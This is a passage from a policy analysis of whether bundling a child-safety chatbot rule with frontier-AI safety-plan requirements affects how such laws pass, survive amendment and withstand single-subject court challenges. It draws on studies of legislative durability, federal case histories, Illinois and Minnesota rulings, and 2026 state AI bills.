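Legislators could set both measures to expire on the same date, but the chatbot rule's supporters might renew only their half, as House Republicans tried to do with farm programmes. A shared enforcement office would bring the two groups together more often, because both would have to defend its budget each year. But a legislature could still fund the chatbot work and leave nobody to check the safety plans.

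Federal preemption could give child-safety groups and supporters of the frontier duties a stronger reason to cooperate, because both would stand to lose if Congress tried to override all state AI laws, and they might have to fight the same proposal several times. But a preemption bill could still separate them fairly easily by leaving child-safety laws in place or by giving those laws' supporters new federal protections, as in the White House's offer to trade online-safety laws for preemption. Child-safety groups that accepted such a deal would get much of what they wanted, and the frontier duties would lose some of their most useful defenders.

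## Statistical studies of how long laws last

The farm bill is a single case, and its unusual expiry rules make it a poor guide to laws in general. Other researchers have followed large numbers of laws, programmes and policies to see which ones last. Their results suggest that how long a law lasts depends heavily on who held power when it passed and who took over later. None of these studies isolates the effect of passing a law as part of a package, so they offer only indirect evidence about the legislator's AI bill.

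### How to measure a law's life

Medical researchers use *survival analysis* to study how long patients live after a diagnosis, and the same method works for laws. The researcher picks a starting date, usually the day the law passed, and an end event, such as the first major amendment, the law's repeal or the end of a programme that the law created. If Congress makes a major amendment to a law after two years and repeals it after thirty, the law lasted either two years or thirty, depending on the event chosen.

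For many laws, the event has not happened by the time the study ends. The researcher knows only that these laws lasted at least until then, a problem called *censoring*. Suppose she follows these four invented laws until 2025.

| Law | Passed | What happened by 2025 | Years observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2005 | amended in 2010 | 5 |
| 2 | 2010 | amended in 2020 | 10 |
| 3 | 2005 | no change | 20 |
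| 4 | 2020 | no change | 5 |

If she leaves out the two unchanged laws, the average life is 7.5 years, which is too low because it omits the law that lasted longest. If she treats both as ending in 2025, the average is 10 years, which is still too low. Survival analysis instead divides the two amendments by 40 years of observation, giving an average hazard of 5 percent a year. Law 4 contributes its five years without amendment, and she doesn't have to guess when it will be amended.

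Small differences in the hazard add up over time. The next table shows the share of laws still untouched if the hazard stays the same every year.

| Years since passage | Annual hazard of 3% | Annual hazard of 4.5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 74% | 63% |
| 20 | 54% | 40% |
| 30 | 40% | 25% |

With a constant hazard of 3 percent a year, 97 percent of the remaining laws survive each year, so about 74 percent (0.97 to the tenth power) are left after ten years. Studies usually let the hazard change as a law ages, and estimate how much each feature of the law, or of the politics around it, raises or lowers the hazard.

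State laws on frontier models are too new for this kind of study, so the best evidence comes from older laws on other subjects.

### Who held power when the law passed

In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied why Congress amends some significant laws soon after passing them and leaves others alone. They found that Congress was more likely to amend a law if it had passed under divided government, when no single party controlled both Congress and the presidency. Amendment was also more likely if the House and Senate had been far apart ideologically when the law passed. Later political conditions, court decisions and features of the law itself also mattered.

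A law can be vulnerable to later change even though both parties accepted it. When each party can block a bill, the final text may contain concessions that neither wanted, and a party that later wins full control can remove the ones it made. A united majority can write the law it prefers from the start, and Maltzman and Shipan argue that it can also better protect that law from later change.

In 2010 the National Science Foundation, a US government research funder, gave the two political scientists about $170,000 to extend the work. According to *Collaborative Research* (2010), a summary from GWIPP, a policy institute at George Washington University, they wanted to know whether Congress uses tactics that help a law survive with little change. Packaging bills together would have been an obvious tactic to test.

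Shipan's final report on the project, reproduced in the grants database Grantome, says that laws lasted longer when they passed under unified government, when the two chambers were ideologically similar, and when the laws were less divisive and less complex. Maltzman's report, also on Grantome, repeats the finding on unified government and adds that the project identified when Congress is more likely to use a sunset or automatic indexing, which adjusts a law's figures without a new vote. Neither report gives a result for package bills.

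Severability clauses, which ask courts to spare the rest of a law when they strike down one part, matter for packages. Shipan reports that these clauses made no difference to how long a law took to reach the courts, although some people argue that they make judges more willing to take a case. The clauses might still make a difference after a law reaches court, for example by saving the chatbot rule if a judge strikes down the safety plan requirement.

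In *Stepping on Congress*, Maltzman, Mark and colleagues (2014) found that courts were more likely to address significant laws that had passed under divided government or when the chambers disagreed. A court addresses a law when it settles what a disputed phrase means, not only when it strikes the law down.

### Why whole laws are a poor guide to their parts

Shipan's findings on divisiveness and complexity are the closest this research comes to a test of packaging, though they suggest opposite effects on how long a package would last. Adding a popular chatbot rule might make the AI bill less divisive, but the second subject would make it more complex.

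The vote on a package can also hide opposition to one of its parts. Suppose 90 of 100 members vote for a bill that contains the chatbot rule and the safety plan requirement, although only 45 would have voted for the requirement alone. The law looks uncontroversial, and such laws tend to last, but 55 members would still prefer to repeal the safety plan requirement. The overall vote is therefore a poor guide to whether that requirement will last.

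Complex laws can also seem shorter-lived simply because they have more parts that can change. Imagine that the chatbot rule and the safety plan requirement each have a 3 percent chance of being changed each year, whether or not they share a bill. After ten years, each has a 74 percent chance of being unchanged. If their fates are independent, the chance that both are unchanged is only 54 percent. A study of whole laws would therefore find that the package had a shorter life, even though packaging had not made either part more likely to be changed.

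Complexity is also hard to separate from divided government. Shaffer (2021) measured the complexity of nearly all the federal laws passed between 1990 and 2014, using the networks of institutions that each law involves. Among important laws, those passed under divided government were more complex, though this did not hold for laws of every kind. Complexity may therefore explain part of why laws passed under divided government don't last as long. But if divided government makes those laws more complex, a model that compares only equally complex laws will understate its effect on how long they last.

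### When a different majority takes over

Studies of what happens after a law passes put more weight on later elections. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, followed every federal domestic programme established between 1971 and 2003, and recorded whether Congress ended or restructured it and how its funding changed. Terminations, restructurings and funding changes were all common, contrary to the belief that government programmes last forever. A programme was at much greater risk when the parties' shares of seats in Congress had changed substantially since its creation.

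Tracking programmes has an advantage over tracking whole laws because one law can create several programmes, and Congress can end one and keep the rest. Supporters of the safety plan requirement should worry about that outcome. But the study compared programmes that faced different later Congresses, and it did not separate programmes that began in packages from those that began in standalone bills.

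In LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”*, the political scientist Jordan Ragusa reported that a landmark federal law's risk of outright repeal rises for about its first five Congresses, or ten years, and then falls steadily. A law's opponents may need several elections to gain the votes to repeal it.

The later fall in the hazard could occur even if no individual law becomes safer with age, because the most vulnerable laws tend to go first. Suppose half of a group of laws have a constant annual hazard of 10 percent and the other half 1 percent. The average starts at 5.5 percent. After twenty years most of the vulnerable laws have gone, and the average for those that remain is about 2 percent. A frontier AI duty that survived its first decade might have become accepted, or it might never have had strong opponents.

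Birkhead and Ragusa (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, asked which Congresses repeal laws. They compiled a list of major repeals from 1877 to 2012. They had to search old newspapers and reference books extensively because, as LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) explains, no government publication tracks repeals.

The repeals came in bursts. They were most common when the majority party was ideologically united and had recently returned to power after a long time in the minority, as Republicans had after the 1994 elections. Such a party has had years to build a list of laws it wants to undo. Factors related to party strength had the largest effects, while many studies of how laws pass give more weight to changes in the views of the members with the deciding votes. In *Congress in Reverse* (2020), Ragusa and Birkhead later examined three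 possible motives for repeal: solving problems, helping the party and satisfying lawmakers' own preferences.

If passage and repeal have different causes, a tactic that wins the last few votes needed to pass a safety plan requirement may do nothing to protect it from a united majority ten years later.

### Policies that barely passed

All of these studies compare laws that may have differed from the start. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff avoided much of this problem in a paper on close referendums. Cowen (2023) published the paper's abstract in *Persistence in policy*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution. A policy that wins 50.5 percent of the vote is probably very similar to one that wins 49.5 percent, but only the first takes effect. Comparing policies just above and just below the passing threshold, a method called *regression discontinuity*, therefore shows the effect of passing.

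Freitas-Groff traced more than 800 state policies put to referendums since 1900 in which the result was within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Passing made a policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 and 100 years later. After a century, just under 80 percent of the policies that had barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that had barely failed. The second figure is that high because many of the failed policies passed at a later attempt, usually within a few decades.

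State policies seem to last much longer in Freitas-Groff's study than federal programmes do in the study by Berry and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from what each study counted. Freitas-Groff treated a policy as in force if some version of it was, so a policy could survive several amendments. Programmes also need money every year, while a rule usually stays in force until someone removes it.

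Freitas-Groff also asked why policies last. He found no sign that people came to like a policy after living with it, or that policies built up their own support. The best explanation was that people stopped paying attention after the vote. Policies that affected more people directly, or had received more news coverage well before the election, were less likely to stay as voters had left them. A policy's overall importance and its cost to the state made no clear difference to whether it lasted.

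This is a concern for frontier duties, because public attention to powerful AI models could easily grow after a law passes. It also means that packaging could help or hurt. A safety plan requirement might attract less notice inside a law that most people think of as a child-safety measure, but each new story about a chatbot harming a child could lead legislators and lobbyists to revisit that law.

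Policies that were easy to adjust, such as taxes, also seemed less persistent. Freitas-Groff looked at a smaller set of proposals in Congress and found that many of those that failed passed later in a weaker form. Frontier duties are easy to adjust, since a legislature can change which developers they cover, how much a safety plan must contain and how large the fines are. A duty that loses one vote may still pass later, though perhaps in a weaker form.

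In his simulations, the effect of passing was about 25 percent smaller after a century for policies with more than 55 percent support. This was because popular policies were more likely to pass eventually even if they failed the first time, not because they ended sooner once passed. A failed vote may therefore do less lasting harm to a popular chatbot rule than to a contested safety plan requirement.

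These figures allow a rough comparison between getting the law passed and keeping it. Suppose the safety plan requirement has a 40 percent chance of passing alone and a 60 percent chance in a package. Suppose also that it has an 80 percent chance of ending up in force if it passes and a 40 percent chance if it fails.

| Route | Chance of passing now | Chance of being in force much later |
| --- | --- | --- |
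| Standalone bill | 40% | 56% |
| Package, if packaging does not affect survival | 60% | 64% |
| Package, if only 67% of duties that pass this way last | 60% | 56% |

With these numbers, packaging could reduce the requirement's durability a fair amount and still be worthwhile. Nobody has measured how large that reduction is. The example also assumes that the requirement is as likely to pass later after a failed package as after a failed standalone bill, which might not be true if the chatbot rule's supporters blamed the requirement for their defeat.

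### Amendments that strengthen a law

If a study counts a law as ended when it is first amended, an amendment that doubles the fines ends the law just as one that removes them does, although most people would not say that a law had ended because the legislature improved it. Maltzman and Shipan recognise that amendments can either strengthen or weaken a law. The table shows how some possible changes to the safety plan requirement would register in counts of amendments and repeals.

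| What the legislature does | Effect on the duty | Count of amendments | Count of repeals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adds an outside audit | stronger | ended | surviving |
| Updates a technical definition so the same developers stay covered | about the same | ended | surviving |
| Exempts most developers | much weaker | ended | surviving |
| Cuts the budget for checking plans | weaker | surviving | surviving |
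| Does nothing while new models fall outside the definition | weaker | surviving | surviving |

The problem in the last row is a particular risk for rules on a fast-changing technology. A law might define the most powerful models by the amount of computing used to train them. If developers later learn to build equally capable models with less computing, the law will cover fewer of the models legislators had in mind, even though its text hasn't changed. Researchers who measured success by counting amendments would rate this neglected law above one that legislators had amended to keep up with the technology.

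The hazard of amendment can even make packaging look harmful when it helps. Suppose a standalone frontier duty has a 2 percent annual chance of a strengthening amendment and a 1 percent chance of a weakening one, for a total hazard of 3 percent. If packaging brings in allies who raise the chance of strengthening to 3.5 percent and leave the chance of weakening unchanged, the total rises to 4.5 percent. On the earlier table, the share of duties still unamended after ten years would fall from 74 to 63 percent, even though packaging had only helped legislators strengthen them.

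Researchers can avoid this by estimating a separate hazard for each kind of change. Shipan's project looked at whether an amendment's backers had supported or opposed the original law, which is a useful clue to the amendment's purpose. But supporters sometimes vote for a weaker version to prevent a full repeal, so researchers still have to read the amendments. They also need to track preemption separately, because Congress can override a state law without changing its text.

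### How to test whether packaged measures last

Krutz's bill histories would be a good place to start. A researcher could take every measure in them that became law, inside or outside a package, and record when Congress later strengthened, weakened or repealed it, regardless of what happened to the rest of the law.

Because leaders choose which bills to attach to a package, a researcher comparing attached measures with those passed alone would need to match measures on the same subject that had faced similar resistance and passed under similar political conditions. The most useful pairs would include a measure that leaders had agreed to attach but that missed the package by accident, for example because its draft was late, and then passed alone.

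## Case histories: which parts of a package survive

The table follows five federal laws that each joined popular measures to contested ones.

| Law | A popular part | A contested part | What fell | How it fell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1994 crime act | Domestic-violence programmes | Ban on assault weapons | The ban, in 2004 | Its sunset arrived |
| 1996 Communications Decency Act | Legal shield for websites (Section 230) | Ban on indecent material that children could see online | The ban, in 1997 | The Supreme Court struck it down |
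| 2006 homeland security spending law | The department's budget | Security rules for chemical plants | The rules, in 2023 | Their sunset arrived |
| 2010 Affordable Care Act | Insurance for people who are already ill | Penalty for having no insurance | The penalty and a long-term care scheme | Congress removed them separately |
| 2022 Inflation Reduction Act | Lower drug prices for older people | Tax credits for clean energy and electric cars | Many of the credits, from 2025 | A new majority cut them |

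All five are well known partly because they lost something important, so they can't show how often packages come apart.

### Sunsets that ended a ban and a set of security rules

In May 1994 the House passed the assault-weapons ban as a standalone bill by 216 votes to 214. Negotiators from the two chambers then put it into a crime bill that also paid for police officers, prisons and domestic-violence programmes. The ban helped turn some members against the whole package, and in August the House voted 225–210 against taking it up. Leaders cut some of the spending and won the next vote.

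The ban covered new sales of certain semi-automatic guns and of magazines holding more than ten rounds. Its supporters had accepted a ten-year sunset as part of the compromise.

Two years later a new Republican majority in the House voted 239–173 to repeal the ban, but the Senate never took up the repeal, so the ban stayed in force. It was due to expire in 2004, however, and extending it required both chambers to agree. The Senate voted 52–47 to attach an extension to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. This worked as a killer amendment, because the bill's own supporters then voted the bill down, 90–8. House leaders never held a vote on extending the ban, and it expired that September. The next year Congress passed the gun makers' bill without the extension.

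The domestic-violence programmes, created by a part of the crime act called the Violence Against Women Act, did much better. Congress renewed them in 2000, 2005, 2013 and 2022. Only one member of either chamber voted against the 2000 bill. Later renewals were harder because the parties disagreed about protections for immigrants, Native American women and gay couples, and the programmes' authorisation lapsed twice. The grants continued because Congress can fund a programme after its authorisation has expired. None of these renewals brought back the weapons ban, and the programmes had plenty of support without the ban's backers.

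A lapse did much more damage to the chemical security rules. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress argued for years about how to protect chemical plants from terrorists. In 2006 it put a short section on this into the Department of Homeland Security's annual spending law. Plants that the department considered high-risk had to assess their weaknesses, write a security plan and get the department's approval. Of all the measures in the five laws, this is the closest to a safety plan requirement for AI developers.

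The section included two concessions. The department could not reject a plan just because it lacked a particular security measure, and the department's authority would end after three years. Congress extended that authority repeatedly, often in spending laws, and in 2014 it passed a separate law that added four more years.

In July 2023 the House voted 409–1 for another extension. Even the chemical industry's main trade association wanted the rules to continue. Senate leaders tried to pass the extension quickly, which required every senator's consent, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. The authority lapsed a few days later. The responsible agency could no longer inspect about 3,200 plants or make them follow their plans, and two years later Congress had still not restored the agency's powers.

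So a sunset is a riskier concession for a safety plan requirement than for a grant programme. If the legislator's opponents insist on a date, she could offer a compulsory review instead, so that the requirement would stay in force if the legislature did nothing.

### A child-protection rule that fell in court

The popular half of an AI package may not be the safer half, as the Communications Decency Act shows. Congress passed the act in 1996 as part of a huge rewrite of telephone, broadcasting and cable law.

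The Senate voted 84–16 for a proposal by Senator James Exon to make it a crime to send minors indecent material online or display it where they could see it. In the House, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden instead proposed letting companies remove offensive material without becoming legally responsible for everything their users posted. The House approved this 420–4. Negotiators kept both, and the Cox-Wyden proposal became Section 230.

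In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down the indecency ban because adults have a constitutional right to see much of the material it covered, and most websites then had no practical way to check a visitor's age. The Court cut the words "or indecent" from one section but kept that section's ban on obscene messages, which the Constitution does not protect. The surrounding communications law contained a severability clause.

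Section 230 was not part of the case. Internet companies built their businesses around it and became powerful defenders of it. Congress narrowed it in 2018 for cases involving sex trafficking but left most of it in place.

Supporters of the indecency ban ended up with very little, despite an overwhelming Senate vote, while companies kept their legal protection. A court could also strike down a chatbot rule if it restricts what a chatbot may say to adults as well as children. A safety plan requirement raises free-speech questions too, because it forces companies to publish something, but a court could easily uphold one measure and strike down the other. If only the safety plan requirement survived, it would no longer be paired with the popular chatbot rule.

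### Removing one part at a time

Many Republicans had promised to repeal the Affordable Care Act. In July 2017 their party controlled both chambers of Congress and the presidency, but the Senate rejected even a slimmed-down repeal bill, 49–51. Five months later the same Senate voted to cut the Act's penalty for going without insurance to zero, starting in 2019.

The penalty had helped make the 2010 package affordable, but it was among the least popular parts of the law. Congressional estimates showed that removing it would save the government more than $300 billion over ten years, because fewer people would sign up for subsidised insurance. Republicans put the change into a 2017 tax bill and used the savings to help pay for tax cuts.

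The insurance market survived without the penalty, partly because subsidies kept insurance affordable for many customers. Supporters of the health law had long argued that the penalty was essential. Insurers could no longer turn away people who were already ill, so without a penalty healthy people might wait until they needed treatment to buy insurance. A practical link between two measures protects the contested one only while people believe that removing it will damage the other.

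Texas and other states then argued that a requirement with no penalty was unconstitutional and that the rest of the law was therefore invalid too. A federal judge agreed in 2018. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in 2021 because the unenforced requirement had not harmed the plaintiffs, so it never decided whether the rest of the law could remain in force without the requirement.

The law's long-term care scheme disappeared with much less of a fight. Workers would have paid premiums and later received cash if they became disabled. Joining was voluntary, so the scheme was likely to attract people who expected to need care, which would have pushed up premiums and driven others away. Congress had required the health secretary to show that the scheme could pay its own way for 75 years, and in 2011 her department concluded that it couldn't. Congress repealed it in a budget deal in January 2013,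 before anyone had enrolled, so the repeal took no benefits away.

Congress later repealed several of the law's taxes and a board meant to control Medicare costs. In 2025 it added work requirements for many people covered by the law's expansion of Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. The law's most popular protections remain, but they did not stop Congress from changing other parts of it.

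Like the Affordable Care Act, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 passed with no Republican votes. Its clean-energy credits seemed better protected than the insurance penalty, because companies used them to finance factories, many in Republican districts. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their Speaker not to repeal all the credits. But in July 2025, only two House Republicans voted against final passage of the party's large tax and spending bill, which cut back many of the credits.

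That law ended the credits for electric cars in September 2025 and those for home improvements three months later. Wind and solar projects had to begin construction by July 2026 or start operating by the end of 2027 to qualify. Nuclear power, batteries and carbon capture kept much of their support. The 2022 law's most popular health measure, which lets Medicare negotiate drug prices, also largely survived, although Congress exempted more drugs for rare diseases.

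Investment did give some protection. Companies that had already started building could often keep their credits, and industries with support in both parties kept more than others. A family that might have bought an electric car in 2027 had invested nothing and had no organisation to represent it.

### What protects a reform after it passes

In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Patashnik studied why some reforms last and others quietly unravel. His cases include airline deregulation, farm subsidies, taxes and emissions trading. He argues that lasting reforms break up the existing network of interest groups and officials around a policy and change the politics that follow. In *How to sustain reforms*, a column about the book, Kelman (2008) writes that the reforms it covers are especially hard to achieve because they serve the general public and often face powerful opponents, a description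 that fits frontier duties well.

Airline deregulation became hard to reverse because Congress closed the agency that had set fares and routes, and airlines then rebuilt their networks. Restoring the old system would have meant creating a new regulator and undoing years of investment. The 1986 tax reform was easier to erode. It removed many special tax breaks in return for lower rates, but the people who wanted a particular break back were better organised than those who liked a simpler tax code.

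People who receive benefits from a programme can also become its defenders. According to Patashnik and Zelizer, President Lyndon Johnson was confident that older people would mobilise to protect Medicare once they had it. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a policy institute, Stuart Kasdin reported that programmes were more likely to survive if they used the tax code or gave people a legal entitlement to benefits. Such programmes can still be cut, as clean-energy tax credits were in 2025.

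This account suggests asking who would lose from repeal, what they have invested, and whether an agency has a stake in the law. By these measures, the domestic-violence programmes are well protected. Shelters, police forces and prosecutors receive grants and have hired staff to do the work, and a federal office runs the programmes. The assault-weapons ban was poorly protected. Nobody could identify the people whose lives it might have saved, and gun makers had put their effort into redesigning weapons to avoid it.

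The table applies these questions to two possible parts of the legislator's AI bill. One requires outside audits of the developers of the most powerful models, and the other is her chatbot rule.

| | Audit duty | Chatbot rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who would lose from repeal? | Audit firms, and a public that may never notice the benefit | Parents, children and child-safety groups |
| What would they have invested? | Audit firms' staff and methods, and developers' testing records | Companies' age checks, filters and parental controls |
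| Which agency might defend it? | An office that reads the audits, if the law creates one | The attorney general, who can bring cases against companies |
| Main weakness | Its strongest opponents also pay for it | Companies may promise to keep the protections voluntarily |

The chatbot rule has an early advantage because parents can understand what they would lose without it. The audit duty needs time to build support, because until the first audits take place, no firm depends on them and no official has used one to find a problem. If the law gives developers three years to prepare, opponents can attack the duty for three years before it has any organised defenders, much as Congress could end the long-term care scheme before anyone joined. Starting earlier with a simpler audit might protect the duty better than starting later with a more demanding one.

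Legislators could also give other people reasons to want the audits. For example, state agencies might agree to buy AI systems only from audited developers. Companies that had paid for an audit would then have a reason to oppose repeal, since it would let unaudited competitors bid for the same contracts.

Audit firms are less reliable allies than they may seem. They would want the duty to continue but also want to keep their clients, so they might support a weaker version that developers found easier to accept. The law would then survive but do little of what the legislator intended.

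The chemical rules show that these protections can fail. The rules had an agency to run them, plants that had invested in them for years and an industry that wanted them renewed, but they still lapsed when one senator objected. Supporters who would easily defeat a repeal bill may not be able to force a vote on renewal.

### One subject per bill

Courts can also strike down a measure because of how the legislature passed it. A single-subject rule lets someone challenge a law even if every part of it would have been valid in a separate bill.

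Bilandic (1997), writing for the Illinois Supreme Court in *Johnson v. Edgar*, explained that the single-subject rule is meant to stop legislators from passing unpopular measures by attaching them to popular ones. The rule is also meant to help legislators understand what they are voting on. Judges usually ask whether a bill's parts have a natural connection to one general subject. They tend to interpret "subject" broadly because a strict reading could invalidate a large share of ordinary laws.

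Severability is harder to apply when a law breaks the single-subject rule than in a case like *Reno*, where the Court could identify the words that violated free speech. A chatbot rule and an unrelated road-building programme might each be legal, and the only problem is that they are in the same bill. Judges who want to save part of such a law can keep whatever fits the subject in its title.

Suppose the legislator's bill is titled "An act relating to the protection of children online". A court that follows the title would keep the chatbot rule and might remove the safety plan requirement. Both parts would fit easily under the title "An act relating to artificial intelligence".

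The rest of a package can also be at risk when a court strikes down one part for another reason, such as violating free speech. Judges then often ask whether the legislature would have passed the remaining parts without the invalid one. A rider may fail this test because it needed the popular measure to pass. If a court struck down the chatbot rule, a developer could use this argument to attack the safety plan requirement. A severability clause would help the legislator respond by stating that she and her colleagues wanted each part to stand alone.

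### Illinois: when the whole package falls

The law in *Johnson v. Edgar* began in 1995 as an eight-page bill about charging prisoners for the cost of their imprisonment and was over 200 pages long when it passed. It created a system for notifying communities about child sex offenders, put a fee on fuel to pay for cleaning up leaking storage tanks, and let employers listen to some of their workers' telephone calls.

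Labour unions sued over the telephone calls, and the owner of an aviation business sued over the fuel fee. Neither lawsuit was mainly about the child-protection measures, but the Illinois Supreme Court struck down the entire law. The state had argued that everything in it concerned public safety. The court replied that such a vague subject would make the single-subject rule almost meaningless.

A trial judge had already blocked the law in May 1996, and the legislature had started passing its parts again in separate bills. The table shows what, according to Bilandic, the legislature had done by the time the Supreme Court ruled a year later.

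| Part of the original law | What the legislature did next |
| --- | --- |
| Community notification about child sex offenders | Passed a very similar version in May 1996 |
| New crime of predatory sexual assault of a child | Passed again in May 1996 |
| Fuel fee | Passed again in May 1996 |
| Employers' right to monitor calls | Passed a narrower and more detailed version in May 1996 |
| Less frequent parole hearings | Addressed in a new law in December 1996 |
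| Tougher penalties for some cannabis offences | Not passed again |
| Rule on using child victims' earlier statements in court | Not passed again |

The main child-protection measures returned within about three weeks of the trial judge's ruling. Employers' right to monitor calls, which the unions had fought, returned in a weaker form. The last two rows are harder to interpret because the legislature may have lacked the votes for those measures or had more urgent things to do.

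The second Illinois case shows how a nearly unanimous vote can hide a serious disagreement. Representative Barbara Flynn Currie said in the Illinois House of Representatives' *Transcription Debate* (1999) that both chambers had passed the Safe Neighborhoods Act almost unanimously in 1994. Prosecutors charged Araceli Cervantes with gunrunning under this broad anti-crime law.

The act also changed the rules for shops that accept vouchers from a food programme for mothers and young children, and set up licensing for privately run youth detention centres. McMorrow (1999), in *The People of the State of Illinois v. Araceli Cervantes*, found no natural connection between these provisions and safer neighbourhoods. Neither chamber had debated the changes for food shops. The court struck down the whole act, nearly five years after it took effect.

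Governor George Ryan and the City of Chicago asked the court to consider saving the valid parts. The other justices refused to rehear the case. McMorrow, who had written the original opinion, disagreed with that refusal but took no position on whether the argument was right.

The legislature then had to vote again, and this time it split over the gun provisions. The 1994 act had made illegal possession of a firearm a felony, a crime that can lead to a year or more in prison. The State of Illinois' *Ryan Signs Safe Neighborhood Package Reinstating Felony Gun Bill And Protecting Citizens* (2000) reports that a dispute over this provision delayed the return of the entire law. In April 2000 the governor signed seven separate bills, including a compromise that gave prosecutors more choice over when to bring felony charges.

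The delay affected people who had nothing to do with the argument about guns. Mothers Against Drunk Driving estimated that the ruling had affected about nine serious drink-driving cases a day. Legislators had split the act into separate bills but still negotiated them as a package. If a court struck down an AI package, the chatbot rule might have to wait while legislators argued about the safety plan.

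### Minnesota: when only the challenged part falls

Minnesota's courts took the opposite approach to an even larger package. On the last night of the 2024 session, a committee of negotiators met for less than nine minutes and folded eight other bills into a tax bill, which grew from about 40 pages to more than 1,400. Both chambers passed it within two hours (Castro 2025, *Minnesota Gun Owners Caucus v. Tim Walz*).

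The law included a ban on binary triggers, which fire a gun once when the user pulls the trigger and again on release. The Minnesota Gun Owners Caucus sued. The state's lawyers admitted that the ban had nothing to do with the subject in the law's title, the operation and financing of state government. In August 2025 Judge Castro blocked the ban and left the rest of the law in place.

The caucus appealed because it wanted the whole law struck down. Writing for the state's Court of Appeals in *Minnesota Gun Owners Caucus vs. Tim Walz, et al*, Larkin (2026) upheld Castro's decision. She shared his concern that the bill had gone far beyond reasonable limits, but the Minnesota Supreme Court had clearly told judges to remove an unrelated provision and keep the rest.

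Democrats in the legislature tried and failed to pass the ban again in 2026, as MPR News' *Minnesota's appeals court won't reinstate law that banned gun trigger mechanism* (2026) reports. They had lost their House majority since the original vote. The Minnesota Gun Owners Caucus says the state did not take the case to the Supreme Court before the deadline, which makes the ruling final.

The gun ban had become law without a separate vote, and after the ruling it needed one. A safety plan requirement that passed in a sprawling package would face the same danger, because its supporters might no longer have a majority by the time a court struck it down.

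Which provisions survive also depends on who sues. The same law tightened rules on buying guns for people who can't legally own them, and the ruling left those rules in place. On the day of Larkin's decision, another panel of the court rejected a challenge to the law by UnitedHealth Group, a health insurer that objected to a provision on contracting. That panel accepted that many of the law's provisions concerned the operation and financing of state government, although one judge wrote separately to lament the loss of the single-subject rule. A frontier AI developer could easily afford a similar lawsuit, and would probably challenge the safety plan requirement.

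This approach does little to discourage huge packages. The political scientist David Schultz told MPR News (2025) that legislators have every reason to keep building them if the worst a court will do is remove one piece. The Illinois approach is a stronger deterrent, but it harms people who rely on the popular measures and had no part in building the package.

### How predictable are the judges?

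Because "one subject" is vague, judges might use it to strike down laws they dislike. Gilbert (2011), in *Does Law Matter*, tested this with cases about ballot propositions, which are proposed laws that citizens vote on directly. He used surveys to measure how many subjects each proposition seemed to contain, then compared the results with how judges had voted.

A judge was 78 percentage points more likely to find a violation in the proposition with the most subjects than in the one with the fewest. Judges' ideology also mattered, especially when a proposition was politically prominent or the law gave no clear answer.

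The 78-point gap is between the two extremes, so it doesn't show that adding one subject to a bill would make much difference. Judges may also be more lenient with legislatures than with the sponsors of ballot propositions. Still, the finding suggests that a bill with two measures on AI is fairly safe, while one that also deals with taxes, guns and roads runs a serious risk of being struck down. A judge's own politics could matter most for a highly publicised measure such as a frontier duty.

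### The rules in four states

The risk for the legislator's bill depends heavily on where she serves.

| State | Does the rule cover an ordinary statewide bill? | What can happen if a bill breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California | Yes | The constitution voids only a part that the title does not cover |
| Illinois | Yes, except for spending bills and bills that reorganise existing law | The state Supreme Court has struck down whole laws |
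| New York | No, only private and local bills | A statewide AI law faces no challenge of this kind |
| Utah | Yes, with exceptions similar to those in Illinois | The constitution does not specify a remedy |

In California, an accurate title gives a bill some protection, though it may not if the title is extremely broad. In *Harbor v. Deukmejian* (1987), the state's Supreme Court decided that "fiscal affairs" was too broad a subject for a bill that changed about 150 sections of state law. Artificial intelligence is a much narrower subject. Utah's HB 286 avoids much of this problem because the two plans it requires are similar and both fit its AI transparency title.

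A separate New York rule limits unrelated provisions in the governor's spending bills. In other bills, legislators can combine a chatbot rule with a safety plan requirement, or almost anything else, without worrying about a single-subject lawsuit.

States also differ on how long a law remains open to challenge. In Iowa, a law can no longer be challenged once officials have placed it in the state's permanent code. Illinois has rejected this *codification rule*, so Cervantes could challenge a 1994 law several years after it took effect. Minnesota's lawyers asked the courts to adopt the rule in the binary-trigger case because the ban was already in the code when the caucus sued. Both courts left that decision to the state's Supreme Court. According to Larkin, Minnesota counted 15 other states that had followed Iowa, but the caucus replied that most of them protect a law only after the legislature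 itself has re-enacted the code.

Illinois, where legislators have considered AI bills, is probably the riskiest of the four states for a large package, though its Supreme Court has become more tolerant of such packages since the 1990s. In *Wirtz v. Quinn* (2011), the court upheld a law that combined new taxes, video gambling and building projects because all of them helped to carry out or pay for the state's construction programme. Block argued in a law-journal note that the court had accepted far too broad a subject.

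A bill that contained only a chatbot rule and a safety plan requirement would be much more focused than any of these laws. The danger would come from what other legislators added in the last days of a session. If the legislator let negotiators add a popular but unrelated measure, such as money for local schools, she might gain votes for her safety plan but would also give developers a way to challenge the entire law in court.

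## State AI bills that joined child protection and frontier duties

In 2026, legislators in at least four states tried to pass bills that combined protections against catastrophic harm with protections for children. Pluribus News reported on such bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. None of the four became law in combined form. They can be roughly compared with other bills from that year that covered only frontier models or only chatbots, and with a broad package Connecticut passed that touched on both.

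| Bill | Contents | Vehicle | Backers and opponents | Votes and outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utah HB 286 | Public safety plan, child protection plan, incident reports | Its own bill | Republican sponsor, AI safety groups and parents for; White House against | Committee 8–0; no vote on the House floor |
| Tennessee HB 1898 / SB 2171 | Similar plans and reports | Its own bill | Republican sponsors for; technology trade associations against; White House sought cuts | House 94–0 after amendments; died in the Senate |
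| Nebraska LB 1083 | One plan for both subjects, incident reports | Its own bill | Republican sponsor, family and church groups for; White House sought cuts | Committee 7–0; cut back to chatbots |
| Illinois SB 3261 | One plan for both subjects, incident reports, audits | Its own bill | Democratic sponsor | Stalled after going to a subcommittee |
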